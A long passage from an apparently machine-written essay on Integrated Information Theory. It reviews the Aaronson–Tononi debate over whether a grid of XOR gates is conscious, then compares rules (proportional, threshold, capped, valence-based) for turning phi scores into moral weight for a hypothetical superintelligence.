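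Wiring sets another limit, especially for expanders. Each gate needs only three wires, but many of those wires must be long. For a phi of a billion bits, roughly a billion wires must cross the middle of the device. In a single flat layer with one wire per micrometre, that middle line would have to be a kilometre long, so the expander would need as much area as the square grid and would lose its advantage. In a solid block with one wire per square micrometre, the wires would fit through a cross-section about three centimetres on each side.

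Aaronson acknowledges that expanders are hard to build for this reason, but he points out that the brain has the same difficulty. Its processing happens mostly in the grey matter near the surface, and the white matter inside is largely cabling. Old Cray supercomputers had a similar layout, with processors on the outside and wires in the middle. If geometry limits the phi of an artificial expander, it also limits the phi of a brain.

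## Tononi's acceptance of the conscious grid, and the dispute over it

In May 2014, a few days after Aaronson's first post, Tononi sent him a 14-page reply, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider*. He agreed that, according to IIT, a large network of XOR gates wired as an expander graph is conscious. He added that the expander wiring is unnecessary, because a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious too. Aaronson published the reply on 30 May with an answer that quoted several of its main passages and praised Tononi for accepting his theory's implications.

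Tononi and Aaronson disagreed about how to test a theory of consciousness. Aaronson thinks no scientific theory can explain why physical processes come with any experience at all, which David Chalmers named the "Hard Problem". He therefore judged IIT by an easier task, which he called the Pretty-Hard Problem. To solve it, a theory must identify which physical systems are conscious and agree with common sense wherever common sense has a clear answer. For example, it should imply that people are conscious, that dogs and horses are conscious but less so, and that rocks and livers are not. Since nobody can observe another system's experience, he considers agreement with common sense basically the only test available.

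A theory's truth does not depend on whether it agrees with common sense. Tononi thought common sense was wrong about the grid. Aaronson counted four arguments for this in Tononi's reply, one against relying on common sense and three in favour of IIT.

### Whether common sense can refute a theory

Aaronson had treated it as obvious that a device that multiplies by a matrix is not conscious. Tononi replied that people once found it just as obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth. He argued that science often overturns common sense, so a theory of consciousness should fit the facts, not people's intuitions.

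Aaronson answered that a definition can correct our intuitions only after it has captured what we meant by the word, which consists largely of clear examples that he calls paradigm cases. For example, a continuous function is roughly one whose graph has no jumps. If someone proposed a new definition under which x² has a jump at 17.5 and a staircase has none, mathematicians would conclude that the definition described something other than continuity, not that they had learned something surprising about x². Similarly, a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice is broken. Physicists could redefine heat as molecular motion because the new definition gave the right answers for boiling water and ice.

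Aaronson's paradigm cases of consciousness include people who are awake, and his paradigm cases of unconsciousness include rocks, walls and Microsoft Word. He treats foetuses, coma patients, fish and future AIs as hard cases, where a good definition could teach us something new. He thinks a definition that ranks an XOR grid as more conscious than a person gets an easy case wrong. He suggested, half seriously, that the two sides use different terms, "paradigm-case consciousness" and "IIT consciousness".

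A reader, Adam McKenty, found a weakness in Aaronson's comparison with heat. We can feel the heat of water, metal and air, but each of us can feel consciousness in only one system. McKenty imagined people who could feel heat only in one electric kettle. They might conclude that a frying pan can't be hot, because it has no plug or switch. Aaronson replied that he was comparing heat with the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. This answers McKenty's objection but weakens Aaronson's argument, because under IIT intelligence is not a reliable sign of consciousness in machines.

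So some of the paradigm cases are more secure than others. Each of us knows directly that at least one person is conscious, but nobody has verified that a wall is not conscious. Still, almost everyone agrees that it isn't, and a theory that contradicts such a widely shared judgement needs strong support from other arguments, which Tononi tries to provide.

### Whether the postulates lead to phi

Tononi argued that phi follows from postulates about what a physical system must be like to support experience. If so, we have as much reason to accept the grid's score as to accept the postulates. Aaronson had trouble understanding them, because terms such as "mechanism" and "causal power" never seemed to reduce to mathematics he recognised, though he said this might be his own fault. He was also less sure that consciousness is "unified" or "singular" than that he was conscious and his toaster was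 not.

His main complaint was that he could not find a derivation of phi in any of the papers he had read. The papers discussed the postulates and then stated the formula. He asked why one should cut a system into two parts rather than three, and why phi needed a special correction for parts of unequal size. He also asked why, if the postulates determined the formula, it was already in its third version.

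Later work answers some of this. IIT 4.0 allows cuts into more than two parts, and its supporters argue that only one measure of intrinsic information has the properties they require. But Tononi and Boly list several other assumptions that the theory needs to get from experience to the formula. One is that physical reality consists of a finite number of smallest units, which change in discrete steps. Another is the principle of maximal existence, "what exists is what exists the most", which the theory uses to choose between overlapping sets of units. A critic could accept all five axioms and still reject either assumption.

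The formula has also kept changing since 2014, while the five axioms have stayed the same. Mayeux's ring of perfect gates is conscious under the 2023 version but not under the 2025 revision, so the axioms alone did not determine whether the ring is conscious.

### Whether the brain data support the grid

Tononi next argued that IIT explains uncontroversial facts about the brain, such as why people lose consciousness in dreamless sleep but not when they lose their cerebellum. He wrote that facts like these, "and not intuitions", should be a theory's primary test.

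Aaronson asked how Tononi knew that the cerebellum is unconscious. It might have a rich consciousness of its own, which surgeons destroy without the patient knowing when they remove it, and dreamless sleep might be full of experiences that nobody remembers. Most people would dismiss both ideas as implausible, but Tononi had just told Aaronson not to dismiss the conscious grid for that reason. Aaronson concluded that if Tononi could cite the cerebellum's unconsciousness as evidence for IIT, critics could cite the grid's as evidence against it. He found a conscious cerebellum far more plausible than a conscious grid, because neuroscientists might one day discover hidden intelligence in the cerebellum.

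Another reader, Matt, defended Tononi by noting that he had written only about "our own consciousness". IIT predicts where the border of a conscious system lies. Patients who have lost their cerebellum report that they are still conscious, which suggests that the cerebellum was outside the border of the experience they are reporting. Whether the cerebellum also had an unreported experience of its own is a separate question. Aaronson replied that this evidence supports IIT only if it lets us infer that the cerebellum has no consciousness at all.

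Matt's interpretation seems right. A theory that correctly predicts which parts of the brain contribute to reported experience has passed a real test. But that test depends on reports, and a grid makes none, so the facts about the cerebellum and sleep can't establish whether a grid is conscious.

### The blank wall and the rope

The title of Tononi's reply comes from his last argument. He argued that the experience of seeing a blank wall is highly structured, even though the wall looks empty. Every location on the wall is present at once, and each is to the left or right of others, above or below them, and near or far from them. The viewer perceives these relations without having to calculate them. Tononi concluded that something physical must specify them all, and that a two-dimensional grid does so.

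Aaronson first took this to mean that a wall must be conscious because looking at it is a rich experience. He objected that a person can smell a rose without the rose being able to smell the person. Virgil Griffith, who had studied IIT under Koch, protested that neither Tononi nor Koch would make such an elementary mistake. Aaronson apologised, but said he still did not know what else the passage could mean.

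Tononi and Boly state the argument more clearly. Someone looking at an empty sky, ignoring its colour, can attend to any patch of it, large or small. They call each patch a spot. Every spot overlaps itself, lies inside larger spots or contains smaller ones, partly overlaps others, and combines with an overlapping spot to make a bigger one. According to Tononi and Boly, the causes and effects within a grid of units are related in exactly these ways.

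They add that most areas at the back of the cortex are organised as grids. Patients with extensive damage there may lose half of visual space altogether and typically don't notice the loss. So the argument is about the viewer's brain, and the wall is only an example. If the brain's grids produce the feeling of space because of their causal structure, and an experience is identical to such a structure, then a similar grid outside a brain should have the same feeling. The argument depends on IIT's identity claim, because otherwise a grid might produce the feeling of space only as part of a brain.

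One reader doubted that all these spatial relations are present in experience, and suggested that we may work out that one point is to the left of another only when we attend to them. The reader cited experiments with briefly displayed images, which suggest that people have little information about an image at first and gain more the longer they see it. Tononi and Boly replied that calculating spatial relations could guide a person's eyes to a target, but would not explain why the whole visual field seems to be there already, even in a dream. The disagreement is hard to settle because each side describes the same experience differently.

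Aaronson preferred another objection. If the experience of seeing a wall supports the consciousness of a grid, he asked, why doesn't the experience of seeing a rope support the consciousness of a line? A rope also looks structured, since some points are further left than others and some lie between others. But a line of gates has a small simplified phi however long it is, so he took IIT to deny that such a line is conscious.

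Later results weaken Aaronson's charge that IIT arbitrarily favours grids over lines. Haun and Tononi modelled spatial experience with a line of units, and Mayeux's ring, which is also one-dimensional, has a structure phi with no upper limit under the 2023 formula. But these results also mean that IIT attributes large amounts of consciousness to something even simpler than a grid.

### A grid in which nothing happens

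Tononi wrote that the causal relations in a grid hold "whether the elements are on or off". Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, describes an extreme case, a very large grid of XOR gates, all at 0. Each gate reads only zeros from its neighbours, so it always stays at 0. The grid's phi is still proportional to the square root of the number of gates.

This is possible because phi depends on what would happen if someone intervened. Changing any single input to an XOR gate changes its output, so the gates along the border of a partition respond equally whether the other gates on their side are all at 0 or a mixture of zeros and ones. The motionless grid therefore has the same simplified phi as a flickering one.

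With other gates, two grids with identical wiring can have very different phi depending on their state, even if neither is changing. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. Suppose we build the grid from AND gates, set them all to 0 and divide it down the middle. Each gate along the border still receives zeros from its own side, so it stays at 0 whatever happens on the other side, and phi is 0. If all the gates are set to 1 instead, the grid also stays unchanged, but each border gate now depends on its neighbour across the border, and phi is high.

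Tononi and Boly distinguish an inactive system from an inactivated one. The XOR grid is inactive, because its gates are at 0 but would respond to a change. If an engineer fixed every gate's output at 0 regardless of its inputs, the grid would be inactivated and its phi would be 0. A recording of the gates would show zeros in both cases, so someone could tell the grids apart only by changing some of the gates and watching the others.

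Mayeux's ring also shows that a system can score highly without any activity. When all its gates are on, each gate takes the XOR of three ones, which is 1, so the ring never changes. Mayeux proved that the ring has its large structure phi in this state.

Tononi and Boly summarise the general view in two formulas. "Being is not happening" means that an experience is a structure in the system's current state, not a process that takes place over time. "Being is not doing" means that an experience is not a function or a computation. In their example, a person looks at the centre of a screen and points to a dot when it appears. A scientist could predict everything the person does by modelling the neurons, or describe the task in terms of attention, recognition and decision. Tononi and Boly argue that neither account explains why the screen looks extended in space.

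According to IIT, a computer could do everything a person does without experiencing anything, while a grid that does nothing could have a vast experience. Critics who object that the grid does nothing intelligent are therefore applying a standard that the theory's proponents reject. But there is very little evidence for this part of the theory beyond the exploratory study of meditators, and nobody has found a conscious brain with no activity.

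The 2025 revision changes the score of a grid of perfect gates to 0. Tononi and Boly accept the principle behind this, that every elementary unit must have some chance of being in either of its two states. Gates that occasionally make mistakes would meet this requirement, but an XOR grid built from them would not stay still for long, because each mistake would spread to the neighbouring gates. According to the theory, the grid could still be conscious before the first mistake.

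### Griffith's letters and the hot ice cube

Griffith, who had recently completed his doctorate and had worked on IIT for six and a half years, sent Aaronson two letters about the dispute in June 2014. He defended parts of the theory but agreed with Aaronson that phi, as it stood, could be at most a necessary condition for consciousness. He thought Tononi might have to "wash his hands of sufficiency claims" before scientists in more mathematical fields would accept IIT. He also agreed "110%" that the missing derivation of phi was a gap in the theory.

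He was more sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is widespread, which he compared to the Kelvin scale of temperature. Kelvin's contemporaries would have found it hard to believe that the coldest thing they had ever touched still contained substantial heat. Similarly, we might be wrong to assume that simple things have no consciousness.

Aaronson replied that he had never objected to attributing a little consciousness to simple things. He objected to attributing far more to a grid than to a human brain, and almost none to a line of similar gates. In his version of the analogy, Kelvin's theory implies that an ice cube is hotter than the Sun but a popsicle is colder. Tononi and Koch see this selectivity as an advantage. In *Consciousness*, they distinguish IIT from panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious, because IIT implies that heaps of sand, groups of people and feedforward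 networks are not conscious.

For an AI that ranks beings by phi, Aaronson's objection is much more serious than a general worry about panpsychism. If phi's only fault were giving stones and thermostats tiny scores instead of zero, humans would still rank far above them. But if phi gets the order wrong, as Aaronson argues, the systems at the top may have no experience at all.

Treating phi as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness avoids the conclusion that the grid is conscious, but it still has strange results. Aaronson pointed out that a brain simulated on a two-dimensional grid of gates might then be conscious, while the same brain simulated by a machine with a one-dimensional tape could not be, even if the two behaved identically. He said he could accept this if IIT's successes elsewhere forced him to, but he didn't think they did.

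A commenter who appears to be Griffith objected that if only physical systems can be conscious, phi should have physical units instead of abstract bits. Aaronson partly defended Tononi. One can describe the same computation as moving electrons, switching transistors or lines of code, and Aaronson saw no reason why phi should be the same for each description. By insisting on the physical components, Tononi at least limits the choice of description.

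### What it means for a grid to be more conscious

In *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, Pautz (2019) says objections like Aaronson's are "not decisive". He argues that if a theory fits the human data and is more elegant than its rivals, we should perhaps accept its strange predictions about other systems, as we do in physics. However, he thinks one can question whether there is currently any reason to believe IIT, because researchers dispute whether the perturbational complexity index is related to phi.

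Pautz's own difficulty is with the phrase "level of consciousness". A rock concert is a more intense experience than a faint noise, and the view of a Paris street is a more complex one than the smell of mint. Experiences also differ in how determinate they are, as a tomato looks sharper straight ahead than at the edge of vision, and in how much of them people take in. Pautz argues that these last two have a maximum, because an experience can't be more than fully determinate and a person can't take in more than all of it. But phi has no maximum, so it cannot measure either of them.

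Intensity and complexity do not seem to fit either. Tononi wrote that a person staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious, but Pautz considers that experience neither intense nor complex. Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* raises the same problem for the grid. IIT's supporters presumably don't mean that a grid with ten times a person's phi has ten times as many experiences, or hears sounds ten times louder.

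Tononi could answer that the experience of a blank wall is complex. Pautz counts the colours, shapes and objects that a person sees, while Tononi and Boly also count the spots and the relations between them. They claim that even an experience of pure darkness and silence is immensely rich. On this interpretation, a giant grid is more conscious than a person because its space contains more spots and relations. The grid might experience a huge, finely divided space with nothing in it.

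A reader called Will similarly took Tononi's reply to mean that a grid would experience two-dimensional space but would not feel pain or smell roses. This makes the claim less absurd than it first sounds, because nobody has to believe that a grid has thoughts or feelings. It also means that a higher score would not by itself make the grid more important morally.

### The accusation of pseudoscience

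The dispute became much more public in September 2023, when 124 researchers signed an open letter called *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness as Pseudoscience*. News reports on the early results of the adversarial collaboration had presented IIT as a leading theory. The signatories objected that the experiments had not tested the theory as a whole. They also complained that IIT implies an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious, possibly more so than a human.

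In 2025, Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues continued the dispute in Nature Neuroscience with *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, which argued that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, which contrasts functionalism with their own approach of starting from experience.

"Pseudoscience" is too harsh a word for IIT as a theory of human brains. The theory has made predictions that could fail, and one did fail in the adversarial collaboration. Tononi and Boly describe another test that is under way. If IIT is right, patients with a blind spot caused by damage to the visual cortex should see the space around it as contracted, and researchers can ask them whether they do.

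The accusation is much stronger against the claim about grids, because nobody can ask a grid what it experiences. IIT's supporters can reply that the claim follows from a theory that has passed tests in humans, and scientists often trust a tested theory about things they cannot observe. But so far the results of those tests fit IIT's identity claim no better than they fit the weaker view that integration is one of several things a conscious brain needs.

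### Auditing a ranking with a grid at the top

If a superintelligence ranked a motionless XOR grid above every human being, an auditor should first check that the AI calculated the score from interventions, since recordings would look the same whether the grid was working or disabled. She should also ask which formula the AI used, since a grid of perfect gates would rank at the bottom under the 2025 revision.

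If the calculation is correct, she should ask what role common sense plays in the ranking. If the AI removes the grid because a conscious grid is absurd, it is using common sense as evidence and should do the same for other systems, including uploads that many people would consider conscious. If it keeps the grid because intuitions don't count, it cannot also cite the widely shared belief that the cerebellum is unconscious as support for phi. This demand for consistency is Aaronson's best point, and it holds whether or not the grid is conscious.

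The auditor should also require the AI to state its evidence for each part of the ranking separately. Brain recordings give some support to ranking a person who is awake above the same person in dreamless sleep, but almost none to ranking a grid above a person. The grid's ranking depends on the identity claim, the extra assumptions behind the formula and the choice of version. A single list of phi values would make the two comparisons look equally reliable.

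The AI might adopt Griffith's position and treat a high phi as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. It could then leave the grid's status open, but it could no longer use phi to decide which of two high-scoring systems is more conscious. It could use phi only to rule out consciousness, and it would still rule it out for every upload on an ordinary computer.

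## From a phi score to moral weight

Suppose a superintelligence had a correct list of phi scores, with 100 for a woman and 10 for a mouse, and could save only the woman or the mouse from a fire. It could reason that the woman counts ten times as much. It could also reason that the two count equally because both are conscious, or that the scores are irrelevant because what matters is how much each would suffer. All three answers are consistent with the scores. To choose among them, the AI needs a rule that turns scores into moral weights, and IIT does not include one.

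### Four rules

In the rules below, w is a being's moral weight and Φ is its structure phi.

- Proportional: w = Φ ÷ 100. Weight rises in step with phi. Dividing by 100 only sets the weight of a waking human at 1.
- Threshold: w = 1 if Φ is at least 5, and 0 otherwise. Every being above the line counts equally.
- Capped: w = Φ ÷ (Φ + 10). Weight rises quickly at first, reaches one half at a score of 10, and then levels off just below 1.
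- Valence-based: a being with a Φ of at least 5 has experiences, and its weight is how strongly it can enjoy or suffer them. Above the line, more phi makes no difference.

The scores in this table are assumptions, except for the feedforward network's zero, which follows from the theory. The sleeper's score is set to match the roughly fiftyfold drop in Tononi and Koch's small simulated network. The line at 5 and the constant 10 are also invented, as are the strengths of feeling (1 for the waking human, 0.8 for the mouse and none for the grid).

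| Being | Phi (assumed) | Proportional | Threshold | Capped | Valence-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Waking human | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Human in dreamless sleep | 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Large XOR grid | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | just under 1 | 0 |

Depending on the rule, the grid is worth 10,000 people, about one person, or nothing, although its score stays the same. The mouse is worth anything from a tenth of a person to a whole one. Each rule uses the current score, so the sleeper loses most or all of her weight until she dreams or wakes, unless the AI also counts her capacity for phi or her future.

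### Weight in proportion to phi

If consciousness makes a being matter, it is natural to think that a being with twice as much consciousness matters twice as much. Koch holds in *The Feeling of Life Itself* that the larger a system's phi is, the more conscious it is. The proportional rule extends this to ethics by setting a being's moral weight in proportion to its phi. The rule draws no arbitrary line between beings that matter and beings that don't, and it agrees with the common view that people count for more than mice and mice for more than worms.

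But the ratios quickly become hard to believe. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates IIT with two toy networks, a mostly feedforward one with a phi of 0.48 ibits and a highly recurrent lattice with a phi of 11,452 ibits. Under the proportional rule, the second has nearly 24,000 times the moral weight of the first, though few people would feel any obligation to either.

The ratios also depend on a choice of scale. Suppose a mouse's structure phi is a 1 followed by 500 zeros and a human's is a 1 followed by 1,000 zeros. If moral weight is proportional to phi, all the mice that have ever lived would together count for less than one person. If it is proportional to the logarithm of phi, which is roughly phi's number of digits, two mice would count for as much as one person. Both rules rank a human above a mouse, and IIT doesn't determine which rule a moral agent should use.

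The proportional rule would rank people too. Nobody knows how much phi varies between healthy adults, but suppose two patients have equally painful broken legs and one patient's cortex scores 20 per cent higher. A hospital that followed the rule would treat that patient first. Most people think that equal pains deserve equal attention, and a difference in wiring that neither patient can notice is not a good enough reason to reject that principle.

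### What "more conscious" could mean

A defender of the proportional rule could reply that a being with more phi has more of whatever makes pain and pleasure important. The defender would then have to explain what that is, and Pautz argues that IIT's supporters have not done so. He compares their claim to saying that phi measures the "bling-value" of a system's consciousness without saying what bling-value is.

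In IIT, a complex has one experience at a time, however high its phi. Having more experiences would support extra moral weight, at least if they felt good or bad, since ten headaches are worse than one. But a higher phi doesn't mean more experiences at once, so it doesn't support extra weight in this way.

If a higher phi score meant more intense experiences, it would matter for pain, though not for everything. Someone at a loud concert does not matter more than someone at a quieter one. Researchers can also already study the intensity of pain more directly. Pautz cites brain scans in which activity in many areas of the human cortex rose linearly with the intensity of pain. In another study, activity in the somatosensory cortex, which registers touch, closely matched people's ratings of laser pulses to the hand. An AI could start from results like these to compare pains, at least in humans,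 without calculating phi.

The level of detail in an experience seems closer to what phi measures, because structure phi is calculated from distinctions and relations. But detail alone does not make a pain worse. A man in a dentist's chair has a more detailed visual experience when he opens his eyes, but that doesn't make his tooth hurt more.

Pautz also considers a reading based on repertoire, the number of different experiences a system could have. Tononi suggested something like it in 2008, when he wrote that consciousness increases in proportion to the repertoire of states a system can tell apart. Pautz objects by giving the case of a person looking at a white screen who loses the capacity to smell without knowing it. Her experience stays exactly the same, yet on this reading she has become less conscious. If she also has a toothache, it hurts as much as before, and a dentist has just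 as much reason to treat it. However, someone who can have more kinds of experience may lose more by dying, which would be a reason to give phi some role in decisions about killing, but not about pain.

The remaining possibility is that phi measures a dimension of experience that humans cannot grasp. Pautz imagines a species that sees nothing except, occasionally, one shade of red. Its members would not understand that colour is a range with many other values. Humans might be similarly stuck at one level of consciousness and unable to imagine the others. Pautz rejects this as an interpretation of IIT, because Tononi and Koch say that our own level rises and falls with age, alertness and alcohol. Such a dimension would also be a poor basis for moral weight, because an AI would be sacrificing people for a quantity that nobody can describe or give a reason to value.

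The philosopher Garrett Mindt, who is sympathetic to IIT, replied to Pautz in Scientific American that consciousness may well lie on a spectrum, and that it would be odd if it peaked in humans. We could not know what a much higher phi is like, just as we cannot know what it is like to be a bat. This is a fair defence of the idea that consciousness has degrees, although in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025) Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say nobody knows whether it does. But it does not answer the moral question, because if we cannot know what a higher degree is like, we also cannot know that it is better, or that a being who has it can be harmed more.

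### Thresholds and caps

If moral weight depends only on whether a phi score exceeds a threshold, everyone above the threshold has the same weight, even if one person's cortex is slightly better connected than another's. This fits the widely held belief that all people have equal moral standing.

The threshold is hard to set. *Reframing the Mind-Body Picture* (2024) expresses IIT itself as a threshold rule, in which a physical system has a mind if Φ > τ. It notes that a very large set of physical systems would qualify if τ were 0, which may seem the natural choice. That set would include a photodiode, which *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) describes as minimally conscious under the theory. A rule that gave equal weight to every being above zero would therefore count a photodiode as much as a child.

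Tononi and Boly expect a brain to contain one large complex surrounded by many tiny ones, which they call "ontological dust". If any phi above zero were enough for full moral weight, each tiny complex in a child's brain would have as much moral weight as a person.

An AI could raise the line until the photodiodes and the dust fell below it, but it would have no principled place to stop, and small changes have large effects. In the table, moving the line from 5 to 11 takes the mouse from the same moral weight as a human to none. Muehlhauser expects the boundary between beings with no experience and beings with some to be fuzzy, like the boundary of life. If he is right, a sharp cut-off would assign very different moral weights to beings that do not differ sharply.

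The capped rule avoids the sudden jump. It also keeps people nearly equal, since a person with a score of 80 would have a weight of 0.89 and a person with a score of 100 would have a weight of 0.91. It also prevents any single grid, however large, from counting for much more than a person.

But these results depend heavily on the constant. If it is 1 instead of 10, the mouse's weight rises to 0.91 and the human's to 0.99, so the rule behaves much like a threshold. If it is 1,000, the human has about nine times the weight of the mouse, and the grid has 11 times the weight of the human, so the rule is close to proportional across the range of animals and people. Someone who picks 10 because it gives sensible answers is relying on prior opinions about mice and people, and very little on phi.

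A defender could justify a cap by arguing that a being needs a certain richness of experience to have a life that can go well or badly, and that anything beyond that adds no moral weight. This is plausible, but it makes consciousness a condition for having interests instead of a measure of how much they count. It also still gives the grid the same weight as a person, although nobody has explained how a grid's life could go well or badly.

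### Whether a grid could suffer

Sid K, a commenter on Aaronson's second post, suggested testing claims about consciousness through ethics, because people are usually unhappy to see a conscious thing destroyed. He wanted to ask Tononi which he would rather see destroyed, a grid of XOR gates or a living human cerebellum. Aaronson replied that he wished he had written the line himself.

The cerebellum has a very low phi according to IIT, so an AI that used the proportional, threshold or capped rule would save a large grid rather than the cerebellum. Sid K admitted that his test was rough, since one can be sorry to lose a favourite coffee mug and might have no qualms about the destruction of Hitler, who was certainly conscious.

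Will, the reader who took Tononi to mean that a grid experiences only two-dimensional space, answered that Sid K was including too much in the meaning of "consciousness". Destroying a person's cerebellum would presumably make them suffer, while a grid feels no pain. Anyone who follows the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for whom the question about animals was "Can they suffer?", can therefore accept that the grid is conscious and still save the cerebellum. Will saw a problem only for people whose rule is never to destroy consciousness, and he asked why anyone would value an experience of empty space so highly.

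Sid K replied that he saw no point in calling the grid conscious if its experience does not affect how we should treat it, does not let anyone communicate with it and leads to no new predictions. This is a reasonable complaint about whether anyone can test the claim, but it does not refute Will's moral point that a being could have experiences that give us no duties towards it.

Will's answer depends on whether the grid cannot suffer. In IIT, pain is what Tononi and Boly call an accidental property, one that an experience may or may not have. They hold that a complex's cause-effect structure accounts for the accidental properties as well as the essential ones, "with no additional ingredients". So if the theory is right, being in pain means having a structure that contains a certain kind of part. Tononi and his colleagues have proposed which structures correspond to experiences of space and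 time, and they are working on objects, colours and sounds. Until someone does the same for pain, nobody can check whether a grid's structure lacks the relevant part.

IIT's supporters still have a good argument for Will's conclusion. If all of a grid's distinctions and relations correspond to spots and the ways they overlap, then the identity claim implies that the grid experiences space and nothing else.

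That argument has a gap, because nobody has worked out the full structure of a large XOR grid. A regular layout doesn't rule out pain either. The somatosensory cortex is laid out as a map of the body, and its activity matched people's pain ratings. But the rest of the brain may have to interpret that activity before it hurts, so this doesn't show that a map alone could suffer.

The answer could also depend on what pleasure and pain are. Some writers on valence have proposed that an experience is pleasant to the degree that its structure is symmetrical. If they are right, a uniform grid might feel intense pleasure, and its symmetry would matter morally. A more familiar view is that pain is a state that makes an animal protect itself. On that view a grid feels no pain, because it protects nothing. But IIT's supporters cannot use this view to reassure anyone that a grid doesn't suffer, since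 they deny that an experience consists in what a system does. By their standard, the fact that a grid doesn't react to being cut up is no evidence that it feels nothing.

An AI using the valence-based rule must therefore allow for some chance that the grid suffers. Suppose the chance is one in a thousand. If the grid's suffering would be as intense as a human's, its expected weight is 0.001 of a person's. If the AI also multiplies suffering by phi, the expected weight is 0.001 × 10,000, or ten people, and the AI is again weighting beings in proportion to phi, as it would under the proportional rule. To avoid this, the AI has to use phi only to decide who has experiences and measure the strength of their feelings some other way.

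### Feeling as the source of value

In *The moral status of conscious subjects*, the philosopher Shepherd gives a theory of value that supports the valence-based rule. He prefers to ask first what is valuable in a mental life and only then which beings have it. Many other accounts of moral status assume that healthy adult humans have the highest status and then look for the feature that explains it. Philosophers have proposed self-consciousness, agency, the capacity to suffer and many other features, with little agreement.

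Shepherd holds that an experience has value for its own sake if and only if it includes affect, such as the painfulness of pain, the warmth of remembering a first love or the gnawing of boredom. To support this, he borrows a case from the philosopher Andrew Lee about two worlds, each with a single creature in it. One creature experiences a slight brightness and nothing else, and the other is not conscious at all. Shepherd does not think the first world is any more valuable than the second.

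The grid is a harder version of this case because, if IIT is right, its experience is immensely rich instead of minimal. But if a little brightness has no value to anyone, it is hard to see how a vast, finely structured space would have any, as long as nobody enjoys it. Someone who agrees about the brightness might still feel that the space is worth something. Muehlhauser's intuition, though, is that he might have no moral concern for a being whose experiences were never pleasant or unpleasant.

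But Shepherd thinks an experience that includes feeling has value because of everything in it, not just the intensity of its pleasure or pain. Watching a loved one suffer is worse than watching a character suffer in a film, even if the distress feels similar. He calls the range of experiences with feeling that a being can have its "evaluative space", and measures its richness by how many kinds of properties the being can experience, how many it can unite in a single experience, and how well its experiences make sense together over time. He compares the capacity for feeling to a painter's skill, and the rest of the mind to the colours, brushes and canvases in the room. In this analogy, a conscious grid would have an enormous canvas but not the skill to paint on it, because it would lack the capacity for feeling.

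Phi may therefore have a use beyond identifying which beings have experiences. Shepherd notes that the capacity to integrate information helps explain how an experience can be complex but coherent. If phi tracked that capacity, then among beings that can feel, those with higher scores might have a greater capacity for both good and bad experiences. It would not follow that every human pain outweighs every animal pain. A dog with a broken leg might suffer more than a woman with a broken arm, because she knows that the hospital will treat her, while the dog may understand only that it is in pain.

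Shepherd also thinks it is not obvious that humans have higher moral status than many other animals. He argues against a "full" moral status that some beings have and others lack, because the richness of experience comes in degrees with no obvious stopping point. He would accept a practical notion of full protection for beings above a certain level of richness. Lawmakers would choose that level for convenience, without claiming that it marks a natural boundary.

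The practical obstacle is measurement. Shepherd mentions the perturbational complexity index as evidence that gradations of consciousness can be measured in principle, but acknowledges that it cannot yet compare different kinds of animal. A single score might also miss what matters. He cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that perception and feeling can evolve separately. Spiders seem to perceive the world in sophisticated ways but show few signs of motivating feelings, while snails and slugs may be the reverse. If a spider had the higher phi, the proportional rule would protect it first, but on Shepherd's view the snail might have the stronger claim.

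Muehlhauser suggests giving weights to different "dimensions of moral concern", such as pain, pleasure and the satisfaction of desires, and combining them to determine how much a being counts. If IIT is correct, phi could in principle help with a narrower task, which is to find out whether the nervous system's damage signals are part of a conscious experience. As a teenager, Muehlhauser sometimes twisted an ankle while playing basketball and felt nothing for about five seconds, until the play ended and the pain rushed in, though his nerves had presumably registered the injury at once. Even if phi could show whether such signals were conscious, someone would need another theory to judge how bad the experience was.

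The valence-based rule also has counterexamples. Phenumb, Muehlhauser's imaginary character who feels nothing when he gets or fails to get what he wants, might still want to finish a book and ask not to be killed before it is done. If he has no other pleasures or pains, the rule gives that request no weight. Some people will accept this, but others will think that a being who has projects and can say what he wants deserves some respect, whatever he feels.

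Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it. An AI on an ordinary computer might then matter morally because it governs itself by its own reasons, although IIT gives it a phi near zero. All four rules would give it almost no weight because they start from phi.

### What IIT's supporters say about ethics

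Koch has drawn moral conclusions from the theory more openly than most of its supporters. Owen (2020), in *Conscious Matter and Matters of Conscience*, reviews the closing chapter of Koch's *The Feeling of Life Itself*, which is about ethics. Koch notes there that all cellular life might be conscious if IIT is right. He urges readers to abandon the idea that humans are "at the center of the ethical universe" and proposes a moral ladder based on consciousness instead. He also recommends vegetarianism. Sentientism, a website about moral concern for all sentient beings, quotes him as saying that he is a vegetarian for the sake of animals.

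Any of the four rules would support Koch's vegetarianism if cattle and pigs have enough phi, can suffer, and lose more by being eaten than people gain by eating them. But if a being's place on the ladder depends on how conscious it is, and phi measures that, then a large enough grid belongs above every human. Someone who finds this unacceptable has to base the ladder on something besides phi.

Owen objects that nothing ethical follows from IIT alone. The theory can imply that animals are conscious, but we need a further premise to connect consciousness with values, rights and duties. Owen finds that premise in the Judeo-Christian tradition, which can also explain why mountains have value. Koch concedes that his ladder cannot account for things that are not conscious, such as an ecosystem. Owen is right that a premise is missing, but it need not be religious. If pigs are conscious and can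 suffer, the premise that suffering is bad, whoever suffers, is enough to give us a reason not to hurt them. But that premise is about suffering, so it supports the valence-based rule much better than a ladder of phi.

Tononi and Boly come closer to an argument for valuing consciousness itself. In their view, a "great divide of being" separates conscious entities, which exist for themselves, from things such as apples, tables and stars, which exist only for something else. Values, goals and ideas of justice fall on the conscious side because they exist only as contents of individual minds. A universe without consciousness would therefore contain nothing that genuinely exists and nothing that anyone values. They conclude that science has been wrong to give human beings a marginal place in nature and to suggest that AI will soon surpass human worth.

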